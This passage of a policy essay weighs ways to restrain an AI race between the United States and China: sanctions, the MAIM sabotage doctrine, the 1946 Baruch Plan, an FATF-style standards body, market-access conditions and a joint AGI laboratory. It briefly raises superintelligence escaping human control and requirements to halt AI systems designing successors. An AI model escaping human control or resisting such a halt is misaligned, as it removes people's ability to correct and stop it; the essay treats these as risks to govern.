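Other governments can impose sanctions without the Council. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, who compiled the standard collection of cases, counted 40 successes among 115 uses of sanctions. In 1997 the political scientist Robert Pape reviewed those 40 and accepted only five. He argued that in many of the others, the target had yielded to military force or had not really made concessions.

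Nicholas Miller, another political scientist, thinks counts like these leave out the main benefit of sanctions. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), he argued that sanctions rarely stop a nuclear weapons programme that has already begun, but that the threat of them keeps many governments from starting one. American laws of the late 1970s made the threat credible by requiring the government to cut off aid to countries that sought the means to build a bomb. Leaders who depended on American trade, aid or protection could see what they would lose. After that, Miller found, only inward-looking governments with little to lose went ahead, and the sanctions against them failed. This convincingly explains why sanctions look so useless, although a deterred government leaves little evidence, and some governments that seem to have been deterred may never have wanted a bomb.

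According to Miller, sanctions deter countries that depend on whoever imposes them. China depends on the United States and its allies for the best chips and memory, and in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and his coauthor Simon Goldstein want to use that kind of dependence. They argue that China will not agree to a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a deal that binds both countries.

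But China can restrict trade too. The rare earth metals used in guided missiles and drones come largely from Chinese refineries, and American data centres use many Chinese components. Trump backed down from a trade war in 2025 after China retaliated effectively, according to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*. By September 2026 his administration had not imposed sanctions on the Chinese companies it accused of copying American models, partly because it feared losing access to rare earths, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. Treasury Secretary Bessent pushed for months for the November rule against renting chips to Chinese companies, which came out only hours before Trump left for a summit with Xi (Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026)).

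This mutual dependence could block sanctions, but it could also hold an agreement together, since each government would know that the other could hurt it. How well this worked would depend on what each thought it could gain by cheating. Losing rare earths for two years might outweigh a six-month lead in chatbots, but it would not outweigh what Bessent thinks is at stake when he says that nothing else would matter if China took the lead.

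### Sabotage and force

A rival could also wreck a dangerous project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, argued that the great powers already live under what they called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. They expected that if one country tried to dominate the world with AI, its rivals would sabotage it before it succeeded. The rivals might start by spying and by bribing insiders to spoil a training run, then launch cyberattacks on the power supply or cooling, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. All three thought governments should make these threats explicit and build data centres far from cities.

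MAIM has one advantage over treaties. A country can carry out its threat of sabotage alone, without a vote that a superpower could veto.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who study AI policy, doubted in 2025 that sabotage would deter as nuclear weapons do. A nuclear attack is obvious, and the victim can reliably retaliate from submarines. But nobody knows exactly when an AI project becomes a bid for dominance, a rival may not notice in time, and an attack might only delay the project. Hendrycks and his colleagues emphasised one trigger for sabotage, the point at which AI systems take over AI research. David Abecassis of MIRI argued that if progress then becomes very fast, a rival would have too little time to react, so the trigger would have to come earlier.

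Supporters can fairly reply that Cold War red lines were vague too. Timing is a more serious difference. Under nuclear deterrence, a government has to retaliate after it has been attacked, but under MAIM it has to attack first, based on intelligence reports, and risk war with a nuclear power over something that has not happened yet. A government that doubts its rival would attack will keep building.

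Sabotage and legal inspections also interfere with each other. Threats to data centres push governments to hide them, as the raids on Osirak and Iran pushed Iraq and Iran to hide nuclear work, and attackers can use a list of declared sites to choose targets.

### Punishment without a veto: the Baruch Plan

The United States once proposed a system that would have dealt with both hidden projects and the veto. In early 1946 the State Department asked a small group led by David Lilienthal, who ran a public electricity company, to work out how the world could control atomic energy. Oppenheimer was its most influential member. The group concluded that inspectors could not police a simple ban on bombs, because if countries owned uranium mines and enrichment plants for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to judge the motives of everybody who worked there.

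The consultants suggested that an international authority should own the mines and run every dangerous plant itself, and license harmless activities such as medical research to individual countries. A country caught mining uranium on its own would then be breaking the rules, whatever it said the uranium was for. The authority would spread its plants around the world. If one government seized those on its territory, everybody would know at once, and the other powers would have plants of their own to fall back on. The plan did not include any punishment.

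President Truman chose Bernard Baruch to present the plan. Baruch, a financier, thought a law without a penalty was worthless. On 14 June 1946 he told the new UN Atomic Energy Commission that violators must face swift and certain punishment, and that no country could use its veto to escape it. Dean Acheson, the senior diplomat who had overseen the original report, thought these terms would add nothing and would almost guarantee a Soviet refusal. If a great power broke the agreement, the others would still have to decide whether to go to war with it, whatever the voting rules were.

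The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later that every country should first ban atomic weapons and destroy those it had within three months, then discuss controls. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. In the meantime, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to a survey of its uranium and stop its own research, under an authority in which American allies held a majority. Two weeks after Gromyko's speech, the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

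In August 1945, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and spies at Los Alamos were sending him the design. Soviet physicists started their first reactor on Christmas Day 1946. A few days later, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto kept the plan from advancing in the Security Council, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

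Historians disagree about whether a better offer would have succeeded. Stalin's programme suggests that he wanted a bomb whatever the Americans offered, and Truman was unwilling to give up his bombs first. The veto clause gave Moscow a respectable reason to refuse, but it was probably not the main reason.

The problem of sequence has returned with AI. Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible" so that they have room to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. But if stopping meant staying behind forever, a lead large enough to make Americans comfortable stopping would give China a good reason to continue. An agreement would probably have to let China catch up somewhat, as Plan A would, or limit both countries at a level that neither had passed.

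### A blacklist for careless countries

Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, thinks a binding treaty between Washington and Beijing is out of reach for now. In *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December, Trager (2026) proposed an international AI standards body that governments could set up within months by a declaration at a summit. It would judge whether each country's laws made its companies behave safely and certify the countries that met the standard, without sending inspectors into companies. The standards might forbid models that pose serious biological risks and require outside testing and a way for people to halt any AI system that is designing its successor.

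His model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering. The leaders of the G7 created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. It has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 countries and territories have promised to follow its standards. The FATF puts countries with weak controls on a grey list and the worst on a black list. Many banks stop dealing with blacklisted countries, because banks that mishandle risky customers can be fined billions of dollars and lose the partners they need to make dollar payments. Investment also becomes more expensive for countries on the grey list.

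Gray-listing does measurable damage, but estimates of its size vary a good deal. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, used machine learning to estimate what would have happened to each country without the listing. It found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP, according to Mwanaspoti's *What Kenya stands to lose*. *Do Warnings Change Behavior*, a study published by the Inter-American Development Bank, put the fall at 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP. It also found a sudden drop of 1.2–1.4 percentage points when listings were announced, which makes it less likely that the listed countries were getting worse anyway.

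Shlomit Wagman (2026), in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, also prefers finance to nuclear weapons as a model for regulating AI, because private companies build AI on commercial equipment that is already spread around the world. Wagman once chaired the task force's risk group, and so has some stake in its reputation, but admits that the task force is "far from perfect".

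An AI version would need something to replace access to dollars. Trager suggests that members refuse to import AI products that depend on badly regulated countries, and refuse to sell those countries chips, cloud computing or the best models. The Netherlands could withhold its chip-printing machines, South Korea its memory, Germany its optical equipment, and Japan and Taiwan their materials. Such promises are usually weak because each member would like the others to bear the cost. To address this, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a country should lose its own certificate if its laws do not punish uncertified countries. Governments could then avoid enforcing the rules only by acting together.

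#### Could it work on the United States or China?

Trager expects both to join, especially if their trading partners do. According to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, which summarises the whole article, he would give them permanent places in a core group that decides by consensus, but still bind them to the rules. They hold more than four-fifths of the world's AI computing power, so a body without them would cover little of it. But the consensus rule would give each of them a veto, so neither could be put on a list against its will. Trager's plan includes this veto, as the great powers' arrangement did in 1945, because they might not join without it.

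The task force has a discouraging record with powerful countries. In 2016 its assessors found that the United States failed to meet several standards, including the one on revealing who owns shell companies, but the task force never put it on the grey list. The task force suspended Russia's membership in 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine, but repeatedly declined Ukrainian requests to blacklist Russia. North Korea and Iran have been on the black list for years, and their governments have changed little in response. The task force mostly influences countries that need foreign banks and cannot retaliate.

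The existing system also relies on American power. Banks obey the lists largely because American regulators can shut them out of the dollar, and nobody puts similar pressure on the United States.

A standards body would still help stop companies from moving abroad to escape regulation. If a company moved to a small country to avoid American rules, that country could not buy chips or sell its services abroad. Cloud providers would report suspicious customers, as banks do. Trager concedes that such a body could not stop secret government projects without chip tracking and on-site inspections, but he thinks it would make both easier to introduce.

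### What the middle powers could refuse

Countries outside the two leaders have very little computing power of their own. The European Union has about 5% of the world's total, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). But these countries do have customers. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, who want countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and the members of the EU to open their combined markets only to AI companies that accept testing before release and independent audits. More than 30 leaders have now endorsed the September call for an international body, up from 22 at its launch. They could agree on terms at the next AI summit, in Geneva in June 2027.

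Countries have more leverage over companies when they act together. Suppose a safety rule costs a company 10% of its revenue. If a country that accounts for 3% of its sales imposes the rule, the company loses less by leaving than by complying. A group of countries that accounts for 40% of its sales can make it comply. Apple, Google, Facebook and Microsoft adopted European privacy rules in 2016 and later to keep their European customers. Trager and colleagues also cite a study of international treaties, which found that those with a trade component were much more likely to have their intended effects.

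Companies can avoid AI rules more easily than they could avoid privacy rules, by withholding their newest models from the regulated market. In 2024 Meta withheld a new model from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation, and kept selling elsewhere. A company could offer Europeans last year's model while training the next one at home. To prevent that, middle powers would have to make access to their markets depend on how a company trains and uses its models internally, as well as on what it sells, and send auditors to check. They would also have to accept worse AI than their competitors have while waiting for the company to give in.

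Other countries could also punish the United States by cutting off its supply of chips, since no American company can build a frontier data centre without Taiwanese processors or South Korean memory. But most of the governments that control these supplies depend on the United States for their defence. If Taiwan cut off Nvidia, it would be punishing the country it relies on for protection. The Netherlands has restricted exports of its best chipmaking machines, but it did so against China and under American pressure.

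Conditions on market access put pressure mainly on companies, but they might influence the American and Chinese governments indirectly. American AI companies that already had to pass foreign audits would lose little if Washington signed up to the same standard, and might lobby for it so that their rivals had to meet it too.

### Rewards for staying in

Members can lose some rewards by cheating. The 2023 paper *International Institutions for Advanced AI* suggests that countries which met international standards could get better access to advanced AI. Trager would offer models, computing power and trade agreements. In the game, a reward that a country keeps until somebody catches it cheating has the same effect as a fine of the same size. If the chance of detection is 10%, the reward, like the fine, has to be worth more than 10 to outweigh a gain of 1.

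Such rewards suit the many countries that want AI and can't build it. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a post on the investor Albert Wenger's blog Continuations, proposes that the United States and China cap the electricity capacity of their new data centres, while other countries that joined the treaty could build more than they have now and serve their own people. A gigawatt site is visible from space, so violations would probably be detected and the penalties could be moderate. The NPT offered nuclear reactors as a reward, and they gave some recipients a start on the bomb. Data centres carry the same danger, because a country that has several gigawatt-scale data centres and no frontier model is well placed to train one.

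Rival suppliers also weaken any offer that comes with conditions. China's World AI Cooperation Organization, which promises developing countries help with AI, gained 29 signatories in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026)), and Perfil's *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA* counts 38 countries. When Huawei bid to build data centres for the Egyptian government, Washington hurried to make a counteroffer. As long as China and the United States compete for customers, a country that fails one side's safety test can turn to the other.

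The second kind of reward changes what a government wants. If a country builds AI because it fears how a rival would use a lead, a believable promise that the rival won't use it that way removes some of the reason to build. American protection did this, imperfectly, for South Korea and Taiwan when they were considering nuclear weapons. Ukraine got a weaker promise in the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, when Russia, the United States and Britain pledged to respect its borders in return for its giving up the Soviet warheads on its soil. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, gave up his nuclear programme in 2003, and was overthrown and killed in 2011 after NATO bombed his forces. North Korean officials have often mentioned Libya's case since.

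No higher authority can guarantee a superpower's safety, so rival superpowers would have to reassure each other in ways that each could check. The United States and the Soviet Union did this in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, when they agreed to build almost no defences against each other's missiles. Each could see that the other had left itself open to retaliation and was therefore unlikely to strike first. The treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew.

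Military planners now worry that a country with much better AI could find a rival's submarines or disable its missiles. A promise not to try would be valuable but very hard to verify. The closest thing so far came in November 2024, when the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. That was easy to agree to because neither government wanted to hand over those decisions anyway, and nobody checks whether they comply.

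China may need less persuading than Americans think. Lee Kwang-hyung, a former president of the South Korean university KAIST, argues in *Why the U.S. and China can’t hit the brakes on AI* that Beijing cares about social stability as much as about catching up. He says it would therefore have strong reasons to control an AI that hacked state institutions or spread disorder.

### One laboratory for everybody

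The most ambitious reward is a share in the most advanced AI itself. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, a single secure laboratory that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop such AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most mental work as well as people can.) Its members would ban this work everywhere else and share the benefits. The plan closely resembles the atomic authority proposed in 1946. In both, a single authority would do all the dangerous work, so it wouldn't have to judge anyone else's reasons for doing it.

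A joint laboratory could deal with several motives at once. Members would have less to fear from each other because their own scientists would be in the building. Researchers who are curious or want to cure diseases would have somewhere to work. It would also lower the prize for cheating, which penalties can't do. A country that built in secret while everyone else stood still could gain a sole lead, but it would most likely come second to a well-funded joint laboratory. In the game, that would lower the lone builder's payoff from 9 or 4 to something like 2, which is less than it gets by staying in. It would then have no reason to cheat even if nobody were watching.

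This works only if the laboratory stays ahead of any secret project, and to stay ahead it has to build the systems that people are afraid of. Someone who fears that a superintelligence would escape human control has little reason to care who runs the laboratory. Miotti now campaigns for a ban.

Defenders of a joint AI laboratory can answer that, without competitors, it could go slowly, test everything and stop when something looked wrong. International projects can go slowly. The seven members of ITER, a fusion reactor in France, signed their agreement in 2006 and hoped to switch it on about ten years later, and research there is now due to start in 2034. But ITER's members don't suspect each other of running a better reactor in secret. If members of the AI laboratory heard rumours of a hidden project, they would have a reason to hurry, and the race would resume within the laboratory.

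Sharing the work also spreads the knowledge of how to do it. Khan got his centrifuge designs from Urenco, an enrichment company set up jointly by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. Someone could likewise leave a joint AI laboratory with a file of model weights, whereas the 1946 consultants could rely on a seized plant staying where it was.

A more modest laboratory could test models, design inspection tools, study how to keep AI under control, and build narrow systems for medicine. It would avoid most of the danger and still give scientists from rival countries a reason to get to know one another, but a country would have as much to gain as before from secretly building something stronger.
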